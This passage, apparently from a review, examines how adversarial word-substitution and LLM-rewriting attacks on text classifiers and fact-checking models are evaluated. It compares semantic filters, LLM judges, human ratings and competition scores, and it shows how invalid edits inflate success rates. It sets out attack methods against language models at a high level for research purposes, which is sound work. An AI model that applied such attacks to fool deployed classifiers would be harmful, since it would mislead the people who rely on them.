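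The Semantics-Preserving Encoder, or SPE, combines seven small classifiers built with fastText, a program designed for speed. fastText gives every word a short vector, averages the vectors of the words in a text and predicts the label from that average. During training, it adjusts the word vectors until texts with different labels have clearly different averages. Two of the classifiers detect sentiment, one trained on film-review sentences from SST-2 and the other on Yelp reviews. The other five recognise emotions, grammatical sentences, types of question on a programming site and, in two cases, whether one sentence follows from another.

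Each classifier *C* produces a vector for a sentence *S*, and SPE averages them:

*e*(*S*) = (*C*₁(*S*) + *C*₂(*S*) + … + *C*₇(*S*))/7.

The filter accepts an edit if the cosine similarity between the averages for the original and edited sentences is above 0.95.

Herel and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "This movie is so good". When "bad" replaced "good", the similarity score was 0.90 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.63 with SPE. When "tasty" replaced it, the scores were 0.89 and 0.95. SPE therefore rejects the antonym but gives a high score to an odd description of a film. Both "good" and "tasty" are praise, so a sentiment classifier has little need to distinguish them. This suggests that SPE is better suited to checking whether an edit kept the label than whether it kept the whole meaning.

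The researchers trained more than 40 classifiers and chose the seven by testing combinations on 400 attacked texts that Morris and colleagues' raters had already scored. Adding more classifiers made the results worse. One of the rejected classifiers had learned to tell formal English from slang, a task that doesn't require separating antonyms.

### The real attack success rate

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler and its stricter version, TFAdjusted, with SPE, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and BERTScore as filters. They attacked RoBERTa classifiers of offensive tweets, hateful tweets, Rotten Tomatoes film-review sentences, and Yelp reviews.

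Five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, then compared up to 100 pairs of texts for each combination of attack, filter and dataset. Ignoring typos and grammar, they rated their agreement that the two texts had a similar meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pair counted as valid if its average rating was at least 2.5. The paper introduced the real attack success rate to report the results, and the table shows it beside the claimed rate for TextFooler.

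| Texts attacked | SPE, claimed | SPE, real | Universal Sentence Encoder, claimed | Universal Sentence Encoder, real | BERTScore, claimed | BERTScore, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3% | 30.7% | 75.4% | 20.4% | 64.2% | 18.6% |
| Hateful tweets | 65.6% | 45.9% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.8% | 37.5% |
| Film-review sentences | 89.0% | 61.4% | 96.4% | 41.5% | 92.7% | 38.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.4% | 36.7% | 90.5% | 7.2% | 89.8% | 7.2% |

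According to the paper's abstract, up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but the table shows that annotators rejected 92% of the Yelp edits that had passed either of the older filters. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the average rejection rate across the four datasets was about 71%.

The abstract also says that SPE raised the real success rate by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1. The 5.1 comes from Yelp. On the other three datasets, the factor for TextFooler was 1.2 to 1.7, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance, since annotators rated only 100 pairs for each filter.

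The cut-off of 2.5 is lenient because it is only the midpoint of the scale. It is equivalent to 3 on the five-point scale for which Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum of 4. A pair rated 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would average 2.6 and count as valid, although three of the five annotators disagreed that the meanings were similar. A stricter cut-off would lower all the real rates. These rates also measure whether the meaning stayed similar rather than whether the correct label stayed the same, so the 92% rejected on Yelp may not all be false positives.

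These results help show how many good edits TFAdjusted's strict thresholds discard. On film-review sentences, ordinary TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder produced an acceptable edit for 41.5% of the texts, while TFAdjusted did so for at most 11.8%, even with SPE, its best filter. By the annotators' lenient standard, the strict attack missed acceptable edits for about 30% of the texts. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, TFAdjusted's claimed success rate was at most 2.6% on any dataset.

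### When the filter has learned the victim model's task

In half of the tests, SPE included a classifier trained for nearly the same task as the victim model. One of its classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and SPE had its largest advantage on the Yelp test. Another was trained on SST-2, which takes its sentences from the same collection as the film-review test.

This overlap should help the filter reject edits that reverse the sentiment, but it can't explain all of the improvement. SPE's gain was about the same for film reviews as for offensive tweets, and none of its classifiers was trained to recognise offensive language. Length may also have contributed to the Yelp result, since changing one word in a long review barely affects a general encoder's output. A sentiment classifier gives most of the weight to the few words that express an opinion, so changing one of them probably affects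 its output more.

The disadvantage is that the filter may share the victim model's mistakes. Suppose both have learned from Yelp reviews that "cheap" is usually a complaint. An attack changes "inexpensive" to "cheap" in an enthusiastic review of a noodle bar, and the victim model changes its prediction to "negative". Readers would still call the review positive, so the model has made a real error. But "cheap" also moves the filter's vector for the review towards those of negative reviews, so the filter may reject the edit and the error would go unrecorded.

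In the extreme case, the filter would be a copy of the victim model and would reject any edit that changed its prediction. No attack could then succeed, so even a poor classifier would appear perfectly robust.

Herel and colleagues' annotators saw only edits that had passed a filter, so their ratings don't measure how many good edits SPE rejected. On tweets, where SPE had no classifier for the victim model's task, it raised TextFooler's real success rate by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. This result is probably the best guide to how much SPE would help elsewhere.

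### A language model that scores edits

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues abandoned vector comparison. They began with a pilot study of five attacks, in which people and the large language model GPT-4 each judged whether the successful edits had kept the meaning.

| Attack | Claimed success rate | Real rate, judged by people | Real rate, judged by GPT-4 | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 95.7 |
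| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 94.7 |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 95.3 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 96.0 |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 95.1 |

BERTScore hardly varied between attacks, although people accepted 56% of A2T's successes and only 12% of BAE's. TextFooler had the highest BERTScore and the second-lowest real success rate.

Zhou and colleagues do not state which dataset the pilot used, how many texts it included or what score an edit needed to count as valid, so the margin of error is unknown. They also report that BAE succeeded against BERT on 96.8% of news stories in their main tests, which is surprisingly high given that Hauser and colleagues had measured 14.3% with TextAttack's version. Zhou and colleagues probably ran BAE with a much looser filter, which would have let through more bad edits.

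GPT-4 would be too slow and expensive to use at every step of an attack, so the researchers used it to train a smaller model to judge edits. They first attacked BERT on 15,300 texts, most of them short film reviews, using TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS. This produced 13,797 successful edits. They gave GPT-4 each edit alongside its original, with the changed words in brackets, and it returned a brief analysis and a score from 1 (a completely different meaning) to 5 (an identical meaning). For example, changing "true star" to "unfeigned star" scored 5, while changing "achieves its main strategic objective" to "perceives its cardinal political objective" scored 1.

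The researchers then trained TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of these examples to write both the analysis and the score. They called the result AVLLM. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of the usual filters. Across the dataset, the rank correlation was 0.27 with BERTScore and 0.23 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the edits.

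The real success rate depends heavily on the minimum score. TextFooler changed BERT's prediction on 93.9% of MR film reviews. The rate falls to 50.3% if only edits scoring at least 2 count, and to 16.0% if the minimum is 3. For BAE, the three rates are 96.3%, 27.0% and 4.9%. The paper defines a valid example as one whose true label is unchanged, but the score measures meaning.

### What an agreement of 0.99 allows

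Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores agreed with people's in 99% of cases, counting scores within one point of each other on the five-point scale as agreement. The scores were identical in 72% of cases. AVLLM's scores were identical to people's in 86% of cases and within one point in 99%.

Agreement within one point is easy to achieve when most scores are low. AVLLM gave a score of 3 or more to only about 5% of BAE's successes against BERT on MR. A judge that gave every edit a 2 would therefore be within one point on at least 95% of them.

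A one-point difference can also decide whether an edit counts as valid. For TextFooler on MR, raising the minimum score from 2 to 3 changed the real success rate by 34 percentage points. If the minimum is 3 and GPT-4 gives a 3 where people would give a 2, the scores count as agreement under the paper's measure, even though the attack succeeds only by GPT-4's score.

The researchers also ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores and people's. But this test compares the two sets of scores as a whole rather than text by text, so it would find no difference if one judge gave the first text a 1 and the second a 5 and the other judge did the reverse. The human scores also came from five of the paper's authors, who used the same instructions as GPT-4. Readers with no connection to the project might have agreed with GPT-4 less.

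The pilot provides better evidence. The real success rates based on GPT-4's judgements differed from those based on people's by 0.1 to 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4 can therefore estimate an attack's overall real success rate reasonably well, even if this is partly because its errors on individual texts cancel out.

A more useful report would give the judge's two error rates at the chosen cut-off. Let *t* be the share of valid edits that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of invalid edits that it accepts by mistake. If *v* is the true share of valid edits, the judge accepts a share *A* = *vt* + (1 − *v*)*f* of all edits. Solving for *v* gives

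*v* = (*A* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of an attack's successes, and human review shows that it accepts 80% of valid edits and 10% of invalid ones. The true share of valid edits is then 29%. If the judge instead accepts 20% of invalid edits, the true share is 17%. When most successes are invalid, a small change in the rate at which the judge accepts invalid edits has a large effect on the estimated share.

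### Rejecting edits after an attack or during it

A judge can reject bad edits after an attack has finished or while it is still searching. The timing matters because an attack normally stops at the first edit that changes the prediction. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever" and stopped. A judge used only after the attack would reject this edit, and the attack would count as a failure on that review. When AVLLM checked candidates during the search, TextFooler instead changed the phrase to "the noblest movie ever", which also changed the prediction.

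Rejecting edits afterwards therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The table gives TextFooler's success rates against BERT.

| Dataset | No judge | Edits scoring below 3 rejected afterwards | Edits scoring below 3 rejected during the search | Edits scoring below 4 rejected during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3% | 5.9% | 43.2% | 36.8% |
| IMDB | 100.0% | 19.2% | 52.1% | 50.7% |
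| MR | 93.9% | 16.0% | 58.0% | 24.0% |
| SST-2 | 99.5% | 17.2% | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| Yelp | 97.9% | 16.8% | 71.0% | 54.0% |

Of every 100 MR reviews that BERT first classified correctly, an estimated 84 withstood TextFooler under the first method and only 42 under the second. BAE's success rate on SST-2 was 2.2% when the judge rejected edits after the search and 82.8% when it rejected them during the search. The published percentages for filtering during the search are consistent with samples of only about 70 to 100 texts per dataset, so each could be off by about ten points, but the gaps between the methods are much larger.

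However, the rates for filtering during the search are probably too high, because an attack that repeatedly queries the judge will tend to find its mistakes. One Yelp reviewer wrote that a show "really wasn't worth seeing". BAE changed this to "almost wasn't needed seeing", and AVLLM accepted it. AVLLM was also trained only on finished attacks, so its training data contained fewer of the candidates that an attack tries after a rejection.

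Random variation in the judge's scores adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues ran AVLLM with a setting that makes its answers partly random, so the same edit can receive different scores. If each bad edit has a 5% chance of passing and the scores are independent, an attack that tries 20 bad edits that change the prediction will get at least one past the judge 64% of the time. Random variation might also help explain why BAE's success rate on IMDB rose from 47.9% to 57.5% when the minimum score went up from 3 to 4, even though a stricter filter should normally make an attack harder.

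The researchers used GPT-4 to check the edits that AVLLM had accepted during the search. They did the same for attacks that used stricter versions of the older filters. The table shows the average for A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler.

| Filter used during the search | MR, claimed | MR, accepted by GPT-4 | SST-2, claimed | SST-2, accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's usual filters | 86.2% | 25.6% | 85.8% | 19.2% |
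| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| BERTScore, at least 0.90 | 42.4% | 14.7% | 44.6% | 16.4% |
| AVLLM, at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 76.3% | 26.1% |
| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| AVLLM, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.4% | 33.2% |

The first row amounts to filtering after the attack, with GPT-4 as the judge. On MR, this gives a real success rate of 25.6%, compared with 37.8% when AVLLM is used in the search with a minimum score of 3. On SST-2, the rate rises from 19.2% to 42.5%. These increases are smaller than AVLLM's own scores suggest, but they confirm that filtering afterwards misses many valid attacks.

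The table also shows that AVLLM keeps more good edits than an encoder does. On MR, GPT-4 accepted 74% of the edits that passed the encoder's threshold of 0.95 and 72% of those that passed AVLLM's threshold of 3. The edits that passed were of similar quality, but the attacks with AVLLM found about ten times as many, because the encoder rejected most of the good edits along with the bad ones.

This comparison favours AVLLM because it had learned to imitate GPT-4's scores. If GPT-4 tends to miss a certain kind of change, AVLLM probably misses it too. Human ratings of the same edits would show how much this matters, but the paper does not report any. AVLLM also slowed the search. On MR, the average time per successful edit rose from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds.

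### How recent papers check their attacks

Some recent papers still report the claimed success rate first and a human check separately. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) presents an attack that changed BERT's prediction on 99.70% of IMDB film reviews with an average of only 27 queries. The attack prepares a list of substitutions that have changed predictions before and tries the highest-scoring ones first.

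Five English teachers then labelled 100 of the edited texts without being told the original labels. On average, they gave 95.6 of the texts their original label. Counting the rest as failed attacks would lower the success rate only to about 95%, so nearly all the claimed successes were real errors by the classifier. This may be partly because the classifier was trained on only 1,000 reviews, as attacks on weaker classifiers tend to produce a smaller share of false positives.

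The teachers were less satisfied with how well the edits preserved meaning, rating their similarity to the originals 3.6 out of 5 on average. They often called the edits clunky or unnatural. The attack's scoring system may have contributed, because it raises or lowers a substitution's score after each attempt according to whether the prediction changed, regardless of meaning. Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, some substitutions rise to the top of the list even though they noticeably change the meaning.

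*LBA*, a 2026 attack, had volunteers label its edited texts and also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether texts had kept their original labels. Label loss was concentrated in one-sentence film reviews.

| Dataset | GPT-4o gave the original label, before the attack | GPT-4o gave the original label, after the attack | GPT-4o rated the edited text fully understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
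| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

These label checks seem to estimate an overall rate fairly reliably. The paper reports results from both GPT-4o and the volunteers for five attacks on two of the datasets, and they never differed by more than about four points. GPT-4o and the volunteers judged texts from attacks with different query limits, which may explain some of the difference. As the last column shows, a label check reveals little about meaning. GPT-4o could still identify the topic of most news stories, but it rated fewer than one in six as fully understandable.

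*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three language models, without a human study, to check 400 successful attacks on automated decision systems. On average, the models classified 96.75% of the attacks as leaving the correct answer unchanged.

### When the victim and the judge are both language models

Some recent attacks use one language model for nearly every step. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the same model classifies a message, explains its classification, plans how to change the result, rewrites the message and scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o in all these roles and a minimum similarity score of 7, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of hateful or offensive tweets and 75.0% of toxic comments.

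Many of these successes may be false positives. In one example, a tweet gave someone a score out of ten and called them an insulting name. The plan was to keep the meaning but remove any hateful or offensive language, and the rewrite replaced the insult with "this person". GPT-4o no longer classified the tweet as hateful, and most readers would probably agree that the rewrite wasn't. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten tweets and comments appeared less aggressive than the originals, but they did not report having people label them.

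GPT-4o nevertheless gave the rewritten tweets an average similarity score of 8.6, the highest of the four tasks for which the paper reports scores. It did recognise a plain reversal, giving a 1 to a pair of sentences in which one called a project a complete success and the other called it a complete failure. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the same pair a cosine similarity of 0.82. The high score for the tweets is understandable, because removing an insult leaves most of what a message says unchanged. But the insult is what made the tweet offensive, so the score measures the wrong thing for this task.

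Llama-3-70B, the other model the researchers tested, made cruder mistakes as a judge. It gave high scores to rewrites of spam that contained only fragments of the original message. It also never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, which made its ten-point scale close to a choice between "similar" and "not similar".

The researchers also tried the rewritten tweets on a separate hate-speech classifier, and all of them changed its classification too. They took this as evidence that the attack works against unfamiliar models. But one would expect the same result if the tweets were no longer hateful.

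When one model is both victim and judge, its answers can conflict. For example, GPT-4o might rate two messages as having the same meaning but classify only one as hateful. The classification may be wrong, or the similarity score may be too high. The attack always counts the classification as the error. Only an independent label for the rewritten message can show which answer was wrong.

Asking the judge for a label instead of a similarity score creates the opposite bias. *LBA* avoided this by having GPT-4o label texts that had fooled BERT. If it had instead used the same question to have GPT-4o label texts that had fooled GPT-4o itself, the model would have repeated its wrong answers and rejected every successful attack, including the valid ones. GPT-4o would then have appeared perfectly robust.

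Using a different model as the judge reduces the problem but may not remove it, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. A judge that labels the altered text rejects valid attacks when it shares the victim's mistakes, so the victim looks more robust than it is. The victim looks less robust than it is if a judge that rates similarity overlooks changes that affect the label, because that judge accepts false positives. High agreement between several language models doesn't rule out either bias.

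Judges can also become less accurate on the unusual texts that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful text, with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

A sample labelled by people can reveal these biases, but only if it includes both accepted and rejected edits. Labels for the accepted edits show how many false positives remain, while labels for the rejected ones are needed to show how many real errors the judge has filtered out.

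## Rewritten false claims that became true

The film *Reign Over Me* came out in 2007, so the claim that it was made in 2010 is false. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, rewrote the claim with the year 2007 and added that some insiders dated the filming to 2005. A model trained to check claims against evidence had classified the original claim as refuted, but did not classify the rewrite that way. By the usual count, the attack succeeded, even though the rewrite corrected the date.

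The example comes from *AtomEval*, an April 2026 study of attacks on fact-verification models. These models take a claim and a passage of evidence, then label the claim "supported" or "refuted". The attacker rewrites a false claim without changing the evidence, and succeeds if the label is no longer "refuted". A language model can rewrite the whole sentence instead of swapping individual words, and the result can be so fluent that nothing looks wrong, even if the false claim has disappeared.

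### Testing whether the false claim is still there

The researchers built an automatic test that accepts a rewrite only if it still makes the original false claim:

1. A language model trained for the purpose splits the original claim into facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect whether it is true. In the film claim, the subject is *Reign Over Me*, the relation is "is", the object is "an American film" and the modifier is "made in 2010".
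2. The program turns each fact back into a plain sentence.
3. A second model judges whether the rewrite implies that sentence. Separate rules compare dates, quantities and words such as "only".
4. The rewrite passes if every original fact passes. A single lost fact is enough to reject it.

Mistral-7B's rewrite failed the test because nobody could recover the year 2010 from it. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, rewrote the same claim to say that insider reports had indicated the film was made in 2010. This version also fooled the victim model, and it passed the test.

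The rewrite must imply the original claim, but the original need not imply the rewrite. Any statement that implies something false is itself false, so if the rewrite still implies the false claim, "refuted" remains the correct answer, whatever else the rewrite adds. Checking only that the original implies the rewrite would not guarantee this, because a false statement can imply a true one. For example, the false claim "made in 2010" implies "made after 2000", which is true of the film. Requiring both directions would be too strict, because it would reject every rewrite that adds a detail.

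This guarantee depends on strict implication. The GPT-4.1 example falls slightly short of that because a sentence about what reports indicate can be true even if the reports are wrong. Most readers would still take the example as repeating the false date.

The test also rejects some rewrites that keep the correct label. Another claim in the study was that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. GPT-4.1 changed "desk" to "piece of furniture", which the test rejects because not every piece of furniture is a desk. But the evidence refutes the new claim just as clearly. If a model misclassified a rewrite like this, the test would leave out a real error.

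### What 4,000 rewrites showed

The researchers took 400 false claims from FEVER, a collection of short claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The victim models were BERT and Google's language model Gemma-7B, both trained on FEVER. Gemma-7B correctly labeled 375 of the original claims as refuted, and BERT 331. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, without access to the victim models' answers.

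The five kinds of rewrite come from *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues earlier attacks. In the table, "claimed" is the attack success rate and "valid" is the real attack success rate according to the test. The last two rows combine all five kinds.

| Kind of rewrite | Generator | Gemma-7B, claimed | Gemma-7B, valid | BERT, claimed | BERT, valid |
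|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% | 2.40% | 12.69% | 10.27% |
| Conversational wording | Mistral-7B | 40.53% | 4.80% | 25.68% | 9.67% |
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% | 7.47% | 57.10% | 51.66% |
| More complex claim | Mistral-7B | 68.27% | 8.80% | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Other facts mixed in | GPT-4.1 | 16.53% | 8.27% | 31.12% | 13.29% |
| Other facts mixed in | Mistral-7B | 37.07% | 4.27% | 58.61% | 14.20% |
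| Details dropped | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 2.13% | 25.08% | 1.51% |
| Details dropped | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% | 49.85% | 0.00% |
| Unsupported detail added | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% | 2.93% | 11.18% | 11.18% |
| Unsupported detail added | Mistral-7B | 41.87% | 6.67% | 38.97% | 12.69% |
| All five | GPT-4.1 | 17.12% | 4.64% | 27.43% | 17.58% |
| All five | Mistral-7B | 53.23% | 4.96% | 52.63% | 10.33% |

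The gap is widest for rewrites that drop details. Mistral-7B fooled Gemma-7B with 294 of these, but only one still contained the false claim. GPT-4.1 rewrote a false claim about *Danger UXB* as the true statement that it "is a television series", and the attack counted as a success.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the detail that makes a claim false is an obvious one to drop. The matching attack in Liu and colleagues' catalogue removes parts of the evidence to test whether a model can detect that too little is left. *AtomEval* applied the same idea to the claim itself, so its instructions made invalid rewrites likely. The 78.40% figure therefore shows how far a raw count can mislead, but it is a poor guide to how much published attack results are exaggerated.

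For rewrites that add a detail, the researchers told both generators to preserve the claim's main assertion. All 48 of GPT-4.1's successes against the two victim models passed the test, compared with 67 of Mistral-7B's 286, so the instructions do not fully explain the difference.

A second automatic check looked at how the invalid rewrites had gone wrong. Among those that fooled Gemma-7B, it found that about 92% had lost or weakened a detail and 62% had moved towards something the evidence supports, with many doing both. The 62% figure is rough because the check found only 63% of the cases that people had marked as moving towards the evidence.

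Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 between the original and the rewrite hardly helped. For rewrites that dropped details, it lowered GPT-4.1's success rate against Gemma-7B only from 41.07% to 40.27%. That threshold is low, but a higher one would have removed the wrong rewrites. Among GPT-4.1's successes against BERT, rewrites that dropped details had an average similarity of 0.84, and 6% were valid. Rewrites that made the claim more complex had a lower average similarity of 0.80, but 90% were valid.

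### Which generator and which model look stronger

Mistral-7B had more claimed successes than GPT-4.1 in all ten comparisons, but each model had more valid successes in five. Against BERT, GPT-4.1 produced a total of 291 valid successes and Mistral-7B produced 171, although Mistral-7B had almost twice as many claimed successes.

Counting only valid attacks also changes the comparison between victim models. With both generators combined, the claimed success rates were similar, at 35% against Gemma-7B and 40% against BERT. The valid rate was 4.8% against Gemma-7B and about three times as high, 14.0%, against BERT.

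Invalid rewrites caused 86% of Gemma-7B's apparent errors, compared with 65% of BERT's. A larger share is expected for a better victim model, and Gemma-7B's answers did follow the meaning more closely, according to a rough calculation. The test accepted 52.5% of a sample of 400 drawn evenly from all the rewrites, whether or not they had fooled a model. If that share holds for the claims each model first classified correctly, Gemma-7B changed its answer on about 9% of valid rewrites and 64% of invalid ones, while BERT did so on about 27% and 55%.

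*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) corrected each attack's effectiveness score by multiplying it by the share of the attack's claims that were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules. An attack that paraphrased claims had the highest raw score, 65.6%, but only 34% of its claims met those conditions. Its corrected score of 22.3% was the lowest in the study, below the 43.5% for unaltered test claims.

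The organisers of a competition held the same year also used this correction. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report that they checked the attackers' claims by hand and found 65% to 85% of them correct in the qualifying entries. But attackers in that competition supplied a label with each claim, so they could turn a false claim into a true one if they changed the label to match. An attack that reuses the original label must keep the claim false.

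The practice did not become standard. Liu and colleagues found that studies of attacks on fact-checking still had no common evaluation method and were inconsistent in reporting whether edits preserved meaning.

### How the test's own mistakes affect low rates

Two experts labelled the 400 sampled rewrites, and the test matched their final labels on 87.5%. It accepted 210 rewrites, of which 170 were valid, a precision of 81%. The experts labelled 180 rewrites valid in all, and the test accepted 94% of these. When the researchers skipped the splitting step and judged each rewrite as a whole, precision fell to 60%.

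The 40 wrongly accepted rewrites matter more than the 10 wrongly rejected ones. The test accepted 18% of the 220 rewrites that the experts called invalid. Suppose an attack fools a model on 300 of 375 claims, but none of the 300 rewrites still makes the original false claim. If 18% of those rewrites pass the test, the measured valid rate would be 14.5%, when the true rate is zero.

The test evidently makes far fewer mistakes when a rewrite simply removes a detail, since it accepted only one of Mistral-7B's 294 successes of that kind against Gemma-7B. The 0.27% valid rate is therefore probably close to correct. The other four valid rates for Mistral-7B against Gemma-7B, between 4% and 9%, are less certain. They are based on 92 accepted rewrites out of 704, and an 18% error rate could account for all 92. Separate error rates for each kind of rewrite would settle the question, but the published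 check combines all five.

Mistakes of this size hardly affect the results for GPT-4.1's complex claims against BERT, where 171 of 189 successes passed. Correcting for both error rates would raise the valid rate from 51.66% to about 54%. Ambiguous names may matter more. In one of these successes, GPT-4.1 described *Danger UXB* as a type of desk that shares its name with a well-known television series. The words "Danger UXB is a desk" are still recoverable, but the name now seems to refer to something other than the series, so evidence about the series arguably no longer refutes the claim. The instructions for complex claims included making names ambiguous, so other successes may have the same problem.

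### Putting the false claim back

The researchers also took 40 invalid rewrites, 20 that had fooled BERT and 20 that had fooled Gemma-7B, and had GPT-4.1 restore the lost facts while changing as little else as possible. All 40 repaired versions passed the test, but only seven still fooled BERT and two still fooled Gemma-7B.

The models classified 31 of the 40 repaired rewrites correctly once the false claim was back, which suggests that they had mostly been responding to the change of meaning. If the style of the rewrites had caused the errors, the models should have misclassified most of the repaired versions too. The repairs may also have brought some sentences closer to the original wording, which the models already classified correctly.

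The nine that still worked are valid attacks by the test's standard, because the false claim was intact. Their success rates, seven in 20 and two in 20, are close to the 27% and 9% estimated above for valid rewrites in general, although samples of 20 have a wide margin of error. An attacker who repaired failed rewrites would therefore find more real errors than the table shows.

### The entry that came first and kept 11% of its meanings

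In a 2024 task run by CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking competitions, six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, ranked the teams by a score called BODEGA, which multiplies three numbers for each text: 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if not, an automatic score for how well the meaning was preserved, and a score for how many characters stayed the same.

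People then judged 100 successful edits from each team, all from attacks on one fact-checking model, a version of RoBERTa trained to resist such edits. In the table, only the first column of figures covers the whole competition. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Team | Average BODEGA score | Automatic meaning score | Changed the answer | Kept the meaning, judged by people | Changed the answer and kept the meaning |
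|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams at the top of the official ranking come last in the final column. SINAI, officially last, replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1", which changes a word's appearance but not its meaning. Agreement between the first two human judges was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third judge settled disagreements. This imperfect reliability cannot explain a gap between 11% and 99%.

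OpenFact's winning method for fact-checking was CLARE, which takes new words from a language model. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) examined some of their team's own edits. About half introduced wrong information, as when a "professional athlete" became a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully kept the meaning.

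Not all of these errors change the correct label. The claim about *Grease* was false and became true, so a model that changed its answer was right. If the athlete claim was false, the maid claim is probably false too, and a model that changed its answer made a real error. The 11% is therefore the share of rewrites that kept their meaning, and the share that kept the correct label could be higher.

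### How averaging hid the changes

Lewoniewski and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the automatic and human scores. BLEURT, the program that scores meaning, may be less sensitive than a person, and the competition averaged BLEURT's scores over the sentences in each text. The team's texts had about six sentences each. If five are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth is reversed in meaning and scores 0.4, the average is still 0.90. The human judges assessed the whole text, so one reversed sentence was enough for them to say that the meaning had changed.

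Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, who designed the score, write in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) that the program splits fact-checking texts into only two parts, the evidence and the claim, before averaging. Unchanged evidence scores 1, so a claim that scores 0.64 gives an average of 0.82, which was OpenFact's result. Even a claim that scored 0 would give an average of 0.50.

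Attackers could also edit the evidence, which they did not do in the *AtomEval* study. Changing a date in a long passage barely affects the passage's score, but it can determine whether the evidence supports the claim.

*AtomEval*'s test avoids this by requiring every fact to pass, so that four preserved facts cannot make up for a fifth that is lost.

The score's designers had seen signs that fact-checking was a difficult case when they read the 20 highest-scoring edits that BERT-Attack had made for each of four tasks. Five of the 20 fact-checking edits changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply, compared with one of the 20 for news articles and none of the 20 for propaganda. A one-sentence claim can depend on a single name or number, while an article makes its point many times.

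Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) later used the same scoring system to test rewriting by language models in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. When their program submitted whole rewritten passages, it changed BERT's answer on 64% of fact-checking texts, with an average meaning score of 0.73. When it broke the rewrites into small changes and applied them gradually, it succeeded on 44%, with an average score of 0.82.

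Two linguists then compared edits from the new attack with those from the best older one. On fact-checking texts where they had a preference, they said the new attack preserved the meaning better 66% of the time. But the better of two edits may still have changed the claim, so the real success rate of either attack remains unknown.
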